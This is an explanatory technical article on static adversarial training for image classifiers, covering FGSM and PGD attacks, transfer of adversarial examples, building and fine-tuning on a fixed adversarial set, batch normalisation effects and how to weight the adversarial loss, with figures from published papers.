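# Static adversarial training: fine-tuning on a fixed set of adversarial examples, the weight of the adversarial loss, and the cost in clean accuracy

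## Adversarial examples and the two ways of training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda. A network labels the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change to the pixels that no viewer would notice, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

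The obvious defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which means training the network on such examples with the correct labels. In static adversarial training, the developer attacks the network once to generate a set of examples, then trains on that fixed set. In dynamic adversarial training, the developer attacks the network again at every training step, so the examples change as the network does.

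### Classifier, loss and budget

A classifier maps each input to one label from a fixed list. An image is represented as a list of numbers, one for each pixel or colour value, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network computes the label using a large set of adjustable weights, its parameters θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on input x when the true label is y. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is near zero when the network gives the true label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

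Ordinary training takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ and moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds θ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. The entry for each pixel is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Most work on images measures this change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction.

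Suppose a classifier for four-pixel images computes the score 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 0.4x₄ and labels the image "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), which is a cat, scores 0.03. An attacker with ε = 0.1 lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the others, which gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6). This reduces the score by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.14, to −0.11, so the classifier labels the image "dog".

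Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in general. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn. This shift grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With the toy classifier's average weight magnitude of 0.35, the same budget of 0.1 would move the score by about 27.

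### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is this attack applied to any network that has a gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. One such step was enough for the panda image, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. FGSM finds the worst change within the budget exactly for a linear classifier, but only approximately for a deep network, because the loss is curved and the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at a distance ε from x.

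Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Each step computes the gradient at the current point xₜ, moves every pixel by a small amount s, and applies the projection Π, which returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget. (Papers usually write the step size as α, but this report uses α for the adversarial weight.) The number of steps times the step size has to be large enough to use the budget. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, point out that their training attack, which takes ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, can change a pixel by at most 0.10, although the nominal budget is 0.3.

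PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured both on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A large network trained normally classified 95.2% of the clean test images correctly, but only 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD with 20 steps. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD.

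### White-box and transfer attacks

Both formulas use the gradient of a particular network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's parameters and gradients. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) extends the term to cover knowledge of the architecture and training data as well. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example against one network and uses it on another, whose parameters may be unknown.

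Adversarial examples made for one network can fool another because networks share some, but not all, of their mistakes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made small distortions of MNIST test digits that fooled one network every time. The same digits fooled a network of a different shape, trained on the same data, 26.2% of the time, and a network of the same shape, trained on different data, 5.9% of the time. The ordinary error rate was about 2%. When they enlarged the distortions by about 40%, the two figures rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size left errors below 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this happens because an adversarial change need only point roughly along the gradient of the target's loss, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights.

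In static training, the stored examples are white-box attacks on the source model, the network the developer attacked to make them. After the first parameter update, the network being trained differs from the source model, so the same examples are transfer attacks on it.

### The two training problems

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the source model. In static training the developer attacks each training input xᵢ once, stores the change δᵢ, and then solves

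minimise over θ: the average over i of (1 − α) · L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + α · L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where each δᵢ comes from an attack on θ₀

Here α, the adversarial weight, is the share of the loss given to adversarial examples. Only θ varies in the expression, so this is ordinary supervised learning on a dataset twice the size.

Dynamic training aims at a different problem, which Mądry and colleagues put in its now usual form:

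minimise over θ: the expected value, over inputs x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the most damaging change within the budget, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding parameters for which even that change does little damage. In practice, for each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the results, and updates θ. Mądry and colleagues train on the adversarial versions alone, which amounts to α = 1.

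Every stored δᵢ lies within the budget, so the loss on a stored example cannot exceed the worst loss in the budget around the same input. With α = 1, static training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the dynamic training objective, and this bound can fall to zero while the dynamic objective stays high. The two are close at the start, when θ = θ₀ and the attack has just searched for the worst δ, but nothing in the static problem keeps them close as θ moves away from θ₀.

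Dynamic training also treats its adversarial examples as constants during each update, which Danskin's theorem justifies. If δ* is the worst change for the current θ, then a small step that lowers the loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed, also lowers the worst loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training. In static training, the theorem covers only the first step, because the stored examples were computed for θ₀.

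Terminology varies from paper to paper. Rivas and Frank write of "on-the-fly" PGD training. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses the terms "static set of adversaries" and "dynamically adjusting adversary", and notes that experiments had not settled which works better against black-box attacks, which are made without access to the target's parameters. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), "Dynamic Adversarial Training" is a specific algorithm that requires better-converged attacks as training goes on, though the term also has a broader general sense. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) combines fresh attacks on the current network with attacks on other networks that stay fixed.

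### Three accuracies

Three numbers describe the outcome of either kind of training. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the fine-tuned network classifies correctly. Fixed-set accuracy is its accuracy on adversarial examples made from test inputs using the source model's parameters. Re-attack accuracy is its accuracy on new adversarial examples made against the fine-tuned network itself.

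The toy classifier shows how the last two can differ. Suppose fine-tuning on the stored input (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6) changes the weights to 0.5, −0.3, −0.4 and 0.2. The clean input now scores 0.09 and the stored adversarial input 0.07, so the classifier gets both right. A new attacker reads the new weights and submits (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4), which scores −0.05, so the classifier again answers "dog". The clean score would have to exceed 0.1 times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which is still 0.14, to withstand every change within the budget. Fine-tuning has changed which perturbation lowers the score most, but not how far that perturbation lowers it. This failure differs from ordinary overfitting to the training images, since a network could do perfectly on unseen images with the old kind of perturbation and still fail against the new kind.

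Dynamic training also leaves a gap between the two kinds of measurement. The large CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained dynamically correctly classified 86.0% of examples made by running seven-step PGD on a copy with ordinary training, but only 50.0% when the same attack was run on the network itself. Old examples are an easier test for almost any network that has changed since they were made. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) reports the same split between "known" and "new" adversarial examples. *Vulnerable Code Search* (August 2026) reports it for a code-search model, where fine-tuning on a mixture reduced the effect of static attacks but left the model highly vulnerable to attacks made on the fine-tuned checkpoint.

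Re-attack accuracy can also be misleading, because it depends on how good the re-attack is. Mądry and colleagues also trained the large network against FGSM, after which it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples, 90.3% of clean images and 0.0% of PGD examples. Tramèr and colleagues explain such results by noting that single-step training has two solutions. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can become so sharply curved near the data that a single gradient step no longer finds the damaging changes, which still exist.

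*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it. Re-attack accuracy should be measured with adaptive attacks, and even then it is an upper bound on the true robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to evaluate them adaptively.

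### Where training on adversarial examples began

Neither of the two papers that started adversarial training used a fixed set. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to find the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They mixed a pool of these adversarial examples into the training data and continuously replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. The pool therefore held examples of different ages, which made the method partly static and partly dynamic. The method was also more elaborate than later versions, with a separate pool for each layer of the network, and it only helped when they perturbed the outputs of the layers as well as the images. They wanted to reduce ordinary test error, which fell below 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 1.6% using only weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights).

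L-BFGS was too slow for much of this. FGSM needs only one gradient computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues could "continually update" their supply of adversarial examples by attacking the current network throughout training. They gave clean and adversarial examples equal weight, and say they tried no other weighting. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples made against the network itself from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network had a slightly higher error rate, 19.6%, on FGSM examples made against the original network, although one would expect examples made against the network itself to cause more errors. Tramèr and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, cite this result as an early hint that networks may remain vulnerable to black-box attacks after adversarial training.

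Training on a fixed set came a little later, as a quick way to use a new attack. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps to the nearest decision boundary. They then fine-tuned trained networks on perturbed images alone, using the same images in all five epochs (passes through the data). *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced a single perturbation that fools a network on most images. After five epochs of fine-tuning on stored perturbations, a new perturbation computed against the fine-tuned network fooled 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning.

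## Building the fixed adversarial set and fine-tuning on it

Most of the decisions in static adversarial training come before any fine-tuning, while the developer builds the dataset. The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Set aside a validation set. Then take a trained classifier as the source model, or train one, and keep a frozen copy of its parameters θ₀. The split has to come first, because otherwise the adversarial version of a validation image can end up in the training data and inflate the validation score.
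2. Attack each training input xᵢ once, using the source model's gradients, to find a change δᵢ within the budget ε. If the attack is too weak, the network classifies most of the results correctly from the start and learns little from them.
3. Label xᵢ + δᵢ with yᵢ, the label of the original input. The source model's own answer will not do, since the purpose of the attack is to make that answer wrong.
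4. Store each clean input with its adversarial version and their label. The file format has to preserve the change: an 8-bit image rounds every pixel to the nearest 1/255, and lossy compression such as JPEG can erase part of a small perturbation.
5. Starting from θ₀, fine-tune on paired batches to lower (1 − α) · L_clean + α · L_adv. Too high a learning rate destroys what the source model had learned about clean images.
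6. After every epoch, measure clean accuracy and fixed-set accuracy on the validation set, whose adversarial versions also come from the source model. Stop when the scores no longer improve, and keep the best checkpoint. With too many epochs the network memorises the stored examples.

Fine-tuning a trained network takes fewer training rounds than training one from scratch. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) makes this point about dynamic fine-tuning, where generating the adversarial examples takes up most of the time. A fixed set of examples has to be generated only once.

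### Attack, budget and source model

Dynamic adversarial training usually works best with the strongest attack that the compute budget allows. The best choice is less clear for a fixed set, because its value after the first update depends on how well its examples transfer to the changed network. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) note that many-step attacks transfer less often than single-step ones. Of the attacks they transferred from separately trained networks, FGSM reduced accuracy the most. But a fine-tuned network starts as a copy of the network used to generate the examples, so PGD examples probably remain more effective than this result suggests.

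FGSM is also safer in static training than in dynamic training in one respect, because the network can't weaken stored examples by learning to curve its loss surface, as it can with fresh FGSM attacks. Tramèr and colleagues included examples generated on fixed networks in ensemble adversarial training for this reason.

Minimal-perturbation attacks such as DeepFool produce examples that lie just across the source model's decision boundary. This is a drawback in a fixed set, because a slight shift in the boundary during fine-tuning is likely to make the model classify them correctly, after which they contribute little to the gradient.

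The budget should cover the largest change the developer expects an attacker to make. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), on fine-tuning models that match images with text, reports that a method trained with a budget of 1/255 became less effective against stronger attacks and may have overfitted to that budget. Even the paper's own two variants averaged just under 6% accuracy at 4/255. A larger budget also requires more capacity from the network. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained eight sizes of the EfficientNet classifier on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, using budgets from 1 to 4 on the 0–255 scale. The smallest network had its best clean accuracy at a budget of 1 (77.6%, against 77.1% at 4), while the largest did best at 4 (85.2%, against 85.0% at 1). Both papers generate attacks during training, so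 their results are only a rough guide to the budget for a stored set.

The examples can come from one source model or several. Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet with single-step attacks against itself. Its error was 40.8% under the worst of several attacks transferred from other networks. When they trained an Inception v3 themselves and rotated the attack between the current network and two fixed source models, this error fell to 34.0%. Adding a third fixed source lowered it only to 33.4%. The error under single-step attacks on the network itself rose from 26.6% to 30.0% with two fixed sources and 43.3% with three, as a smaller share of the batches attacked the current network. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that variety among the sources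 adds only a little.

They also prove a bound on the error under a future transfer attack. The bound holds if the network resists attacks from its fixed sources and the new attack is not much stronger than those attacks on average. It does not cover white-box attacks.

An adversarially trained network can be a poor source of adversarial examples. Single-step examples made against an ordinary Inception v3 produced a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4. Examples made with the same attack against an adversarially trained Inception v3, whose gradients no longer reliably showed how its loss would change, produced a 31.1% error rate.

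### How many examples

The developer may attack every training input or only a fraction. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Thakur, Ding and Li, 2020) varied the number on CIFAR-10, adding between 9,000 and 50,000 adversarial images to all 50,000 clean training images. One of the paper's attacks, Generative Adversarial Perturbations, trains a generator network to output a single pattern, which the attacker adds to every image. The other attack in the table below, FGSM, computes a new perturbation for each image. The fooling ratio is the share of images on which an attack changes the network's answer. Before retraining, it was 82% for the shared pattern and 92.8% for FGSM.

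| Adversarial images added | Share of the training set | Fixed-set accuracy, shared pattern | Fooling ratio after retraining, shared pattern | Fooling ratio after retraining, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | 91.1% | 13% | 44.7% |
| 25,000 | 33% | 90.2% | 16% | 44.0% |
| 12,500 | 20% | 88.5% | 24% | 46.7% |
| 9,000 | 15% | 86.6% | 26% | 47.8% |

A shared pattern is an easy thing to learn. Every adversarial image in the set repeats the same lesson, which is to ignore one particular direction of change, and so 9,000 images already bring the fooling ratio down from 82% to 26%. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images, the number hardly mattered: the ratio fell from 92% to 22% with 100,000 adversarial images and to 24% with 25,000. For FGSM the number made little difference on either dataset, but the ratio stayed well above 40%. More examples from the same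 source model evidently do not supply what the network lacks against a new FGSM attack. (Thakur and colleagues also re-attacked their retrained networks with DeepFool and another strong attack, both of which succeeded almost every time.)

The second column, calculated from the first, shows that the adversarial share of the loss falls along with the number of images. If every image counts equally, the adversarial weight α drops from 0.5 to about 0.15, so the table cannot separate the effect of a lower weight from the effect of fewer examples. A developer with a small set could test the difference by drawing the stored examples more often. Thakur and colleagues also do not say whether they trained a new generator against the retrained network before measuring the 13%. If they reused the old pattern, a new one might be more effective against that network.

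Some developers instead store several adversarial copies of each input. Rivas and Frank combined their clean data with ten PGD copies generated against a frozen model. If every example has equal weight, α is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the number of copies also sets α unless the developer corrects for it. The copies differ only if the attack is randomized, for example by a random starting point. Extra copies train the network on more of the changes that would have fooled the source model, but provide no information about the changes that will fool the fine-tuned one.

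Adversarial images sometimes come without labels, for instance when a developer collects them from real attacks. Thakur and colleagues compressed each image's pixels to 300 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for TinyImageNet, then gave each adversarial image the label of the nearest clean image. About 98% of the labels were right. They tested this only on shared-pattern images.

### Batch normalisation in paired batches

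Most convolutional image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activations on a steady scale. For each channel, the layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. During training, μ and σ are computed from the current batch, while at test time the layer uses running averages collected during training.

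Paired batches complicate this because clean and adversarial images can produce different activations. Suppose a channel averages 1.0 on clean images and 1.6 on adversarial ones. The mean of a paired batch is 1.3, and subtracting it centres the clean activations on −0.3 and the adversarial ones on +0.3 (before division by σ), so later layers have to handle both.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch can lower accuracy under attack, mainly because the two kinds are normalised together. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with 30-step PGD and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and tested it with 2,000-step PGD attacks. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images in each batch, accuracy under attack was 20.9%. It rose as they removed clean images, reaching 39.2% with none left.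 When they put the clean images back but gave them separate normalisation layers, accuracy was 38.3%. Group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so never mixes the two kinds, gave 39.0%.

Xie and colleagues used the same technique to improve clean accuracy. In their method, AdvProp, clean images pass through the main normalisation layers and adversarial images through auxiliary ones, which the developer discards after training. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 had a clean accuracy of 79.0%, which adversarial training lowered by 2.0 points with shared layers but raised by 0.8 points with separate ones. The advantage of separate layers shrank in larger EfficientNets, to only 0.1 points in the largest.

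Using separate batch-normalization layers for clean and adversarial inputs requires choosing between them at test time, when nobody knows whether an input is adversarial. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, show how much this choice affects the results. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weighting clean and adversarial images equally, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested it with ten-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger attack that combines several others.

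| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared layer | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Separate layers, adversarial one used at test time | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Separate layers, clean one used at test time | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Separate γ and β only, adversarial ones used at test time | 81.9% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| Separate μ and σ only, adversarial ones used at test time | 85.5% | 49.4% | 43.0% |

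The shared layer looks fine under ten-step PGD, and a developer who tested with nothing stronger would miss the problem.

The last two rows are evidence about why separate layers help. Xie and Yuille argue that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so no single μ and σ suits both. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) supports this by comparing two ImageNet networks, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial images, whose running means and variances differ clearly. But the two networks also have different weights, which would change the statistics even if the images were the same. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to a plot by Xie and Yuille. When they held γ and β fixed, most of the difference between clean and adversarial statistics disappeared. In their experiments, separate γ and β alone recovered nearly all the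 robustness. Separate statistics alone did so at 8/255 but not at 16/255, where AutoAttack accuracy was 10.6%, compared with 23.1% for fully separate layers. They suggest that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks, and that the network needs a few separate parameters for each. This explanation fits the evidence better, but the remedy is still to use separate layers.

All of these experiments generated their attacks during training. The mechanism should carry over to stored examples, since a normalisation layer computes the same averages wherever the images come from, but the size of the effect may differ. Stored examples become weaker as the network moves away from its source, so their activations probably drift closer to the clean ones. Xie and Yuille found no such weakness at a budget of 8. The numbers above also measure robustness to white-box attacks, and separate layers cannot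 provide that robustness if the network never learned it from the stored examples.

The source model's batch-normalisation layers store running averages computed from clean images alone. Fine-tuning on paired batches shifts these averages towards those of the combined clean and adversarial images, which can lower clean accuracy even if the other parameters barely change. The developer can freeze the averages or use separate normalisation layers for the adversarial images. In either case, accuracy tests should use the stored averages, as the deployed network will. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) found that normalising each test batch by its own statistics raised accuracy on adversarial images and lowered it on clean ones.

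### Which layers to train, and when to stop

Training only the last layers takes less compute and preserves most of what the source model has learned. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* froze the convolutional layers of a breast-tissue image classifier and retrained only the dense layers after them. The defended network resisted 90% of the stored adversarial examples. But the frozen layers still turn each adversarial image into the same features as before, and the dense layers can only learn to label those features differently, so an attacker can still use every weakness in the frozen layers.

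Xie and Yuille tested a more extreme version. They took a network trained on clean images and retuned only its normalisation layers on adversarial images, and its accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 0%. Retuning the normalisation layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images, by contrast, raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Robustness seems to require changes to the convolutional filters, so a developer who wants more than resistance to the stored examples should train all the layers.

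Fine-tuning runs are usually short. The original DeepFool experiments used five epochs, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which repeatedly attacks and retrains a text classifier, allows at most five per round. There is no standard number of epochs, because the right number depends on the learning rate and the size of the set. A small set needs more care, because the network sees each example more often for the same number of updates.

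The stopping rule matters for the same reason. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) fine-tuned detectors of AI-generated images on their original training data plus 6,000 adversarial examples. After each epoch, it scored the detector as 0.6 times its validation accuracy plus 0.4 times its accuracy on the adversarial examples, and it kept the checkpoint with the highest score. These were the same 6,000 examples used for training, so 40% of the score rewards memorisation. Scoring on held-out inputs attacked with the source model would fix this. The score would still measure only fixed-set accuracy, so attacking the current checkpoint on a few hundred validation inputs is also worthwhile.

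### Fixing the perturbation itself

One variant saves computation by adding a single stored perturbation to many images instead of attacking each one. In *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yan and Ng (2021) use it to adapt a network to each input that arrives after deployment. Their base networks have already had dynamic adversarial training. Given an input x′, which may be adversarial, the method records the network's predicted class and then runs PGD on x′ to find a nearby input x″ that the network classifies differently. On CIFAR-10, one of the two predicted classes is correct about 87% of the time. The method adds the difference x″ − x′ to training images from these two classes and fine-tunes the network on only the perturbed images (equivalent to α = 1) for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. The adapted network then classifies x′.

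Fine-tuning with the fixed perturbation raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 46.8% to 64.5%, while generating new single-step attacks during fine-tuning raised it to 61.3%. But another table in the paper lists 64.5% as the result for new attacks, so it is unclear which did better. For a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, the fixed perturbation raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.2% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 95.4% to 94.3% on MNIST. Classifying one image took 7.75 seconds with the fixed perturbation and 12.78 seconds with new attacks, compared with about 0.002 seconds for the unadapted network.

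Yan and Ng tested the network on the same adversarial inputs before and after adaptation, so their result is closer to fixed-set accuracy than to re-attack accuracy. They argue that the randomness of the fine-tuning makes the adapted network hard to attack. But they found that the gradient changed sign between two runs on only 8.7% of pixels, so an attacker who ran the adaptation himself would have a mostly accurate gradient.

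## Choosing the weight of the adversarial loss

Once the developer has stored the adversarial examples, fine-tuning still needs a value for the adversarial weight α in

L = (1 − α) · L_clean + α · L_adv

L_clean is the average cross-entropy loss on the clean inputs, and L_adv is the average loss on their adversarial versions. The network trains only on clean inputs when α = 0 and only on adversarial ones when α = 1. Because the two weights add up to 1, changing α shifts the emphasis between the two losses without rescaling the whole loss.

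Many papers instead write L_clean + β · L_adv. This has the same minimum as the loss above when α = β/(1 + β), so β = 1 means α = 0.5. But its gradient is 1 + β times as large, so with plain gradient descent, raising β also raises the effective learning rate. A developer who copies β from a paper with a different learning rate should allow for this.

The adversarial loss's influence on the network also depends on how well the network already classifies each image. Cross-entropy pushes up the true label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. At the start of fine-tuning, p might be 0.95 on a clean image and 0.02 on the stored adversarial version. With α = 0.5, the adversarial image then supplies 0.98/(0.98 + 0.05), or about 95%, of the push. An equal split would need α ≈ 0.05. Once the network has learned the stored example and p is 0.95 on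 both versions, α = 0.5 gives an equal split. In dynamic training, each new attack raises the adversarial loss again, so the adversarial term keeps most of its influence. The same α therefore probably gives the adversarial loss less influence in static training than in dynamic training.

### Loss weight and sampling ratio

A developer can set α by weighting the loss, or by changing how often training draws an adversarial example. If each draw is adversarial with probability α and all examples count equally, the expected gradient is (1 − α) · ∇L_clean + α · ∇L_adv, exactly the gradient of the weighted loss. More generally, c clean examples with a weight of 1 and k adversarial examples with a weight of w give

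α = kw / (c + kw)

Rivas and Frank use ten unweighted adversarial copies of each clean example (c = 1, k = 10, w = 1), which gives the α of about 0.91 mentioned earlier. To keep all ten copies but give clean and adversarial examples equal total weight, the developer can set w = 0.1, or draw one of the ten at random each time the clean example comes up.

The two methods differ in gradient noise. Suppose a batch holds m examples whose gradients vary independently with variance σ². If αm of them are adversarial and all count equally, the batch gradient has variance σ²/m. If half of them are adversarial and the developer weights the two halves by α and 1 − α, the variance is 2σ²((1 − α)² + α²)/m. The variances are equal at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.9 the weighted batch has 1.64 times the variance, because half of its examples are clean and have little weight. Paired batches may be noisier still,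 since two versions of one image often give similar gradients and so carry less information than two different images.

Weighting the loss and sampling adversarial images also differ in their effect on batch normalisation, because the loss weight does not affect the layer's mean. The channel from the previous section, which averages 1.0 on clean images and 1.6 on adversarial ones, has a mean of 1.3 in a paired batch whatever the value of α. Sampling adversarial images at a rate of α = 0.2 would give a mean of 1.12. So a developer who lowers the loss weight to protect clean accuracy still normalises the clean images with statistics that come half from adversarial ones, unless the network has separate normalisation layers for each.

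### The first published settings

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally, as an initial guess. (Their α multiplies the clean loss, so any value other than 0.5 must be converted to get the adversarial weight.) They generated new adversarial examples throughout training, and at this weight adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST, a small dataset. Clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network, which overfitted slightly under ordinary training, it fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

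Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved to ImageNet and used a lower weight. Their loss is

L = [ sum of clean losses + λ · sum of adversarial losses ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

where m is the batch size, k is the number of adversarial images in the batch, and λ is the weight of each one. They used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, so α = 4.8/20.8, or about 0.23. They generated the adversarial images at every step, using a single gradient step towards the class that the current network considered least likely. Each adversarial image replaced its clean original, so these were mixed batches but not paired ones. They found that every batch had to contain both kinds for adversarial training to work with batch normalisation. Earlier experiments by others on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had replaced the whole batch with adversarial images without losing clean accuracy,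 but on ImageNet this did cost accuracy.

They also varied k. The paper does not specify whether λ stayed at 0.3 in this sweep, so the table gives α for both λ = 0.3 and λ = 1. Budgets are on the 0–255 scale. Testing used the same single-step attack as training.

| Adversarial images in a batch of 32 | α if λ = 0.3 | α if λ = 1 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, budget 2 | Accuracy, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
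| 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch supplied most of the benefit without lowering clean accuracy. Going from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and brought almost no further benefit. Part of that drop may come from normalisation rather than the loss, since a batch of 32 adversarial images adds no clean images to the running averages. The sweep's more serious weakness is its test attack, discussed in the last part of this section.

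### Penalising disagreement within a pair

The weighted loss treats an image and its adversarial version as two separate examples that happen to share a label. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, point out that the network therefore gets no signal that the adversarial cat is closer to this particular cat than to any other. They add a term that compares the two versions' logits, which are the scores z that the network computes before turning them into probabilities:

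L_clean + L_adv + λ · average over i of D( z(xᵢ), z(xᵢ + δᵢ) )

Here D is an L² loss, which grows as the two sets of logits move apart. The first two terms amount to α = 0.5. Kannan and colleagues say that this mixture performed better than training on adversarial images alone and that it helps maintain clean accuracy. The pairing weight λ is a separate choice. On MNIST, values from about 0.2 to 1 worked. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, most values from 0.5 to 1 worked, and values above 2 brought no benefit over plain adversarial training.

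"Adversarial Logit Pairing" generated its adversarial examples during training. With λ = 1, logit pairing raised MNIST accuracy under white-box PGD from 93.2% to 96.4%, and with λ = 0.5 it raised SVHN accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9%. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points on MNIST and fell by 0.7 on SVHN. The largest gain was on ImageNet, where accuracy under the worst of several white-box attacks rose from 3.9% to 27.9%. These attacks used at most ten steps and were targeted, so they succeeded only if they produced a particular wrong class.

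The ImageNet result did not hold up for the networks that the team released. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD on one of them for up to 1,000 steps. With the same budget of 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen class 98.6% of the time. Raising the number of steps in the original evaluation code from 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy substantially. Plots of the loss around test images showed that the surface was sometimes bumpier, which slowed the progress of gradient steps. The attack needed more steps than on an ordinary network but was just as effective.

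Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but replied that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased networks. The 27.9% has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted, but a ten-step evaluation is weak evidence for it. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) raises a similar objection to logit pairing methods in general.

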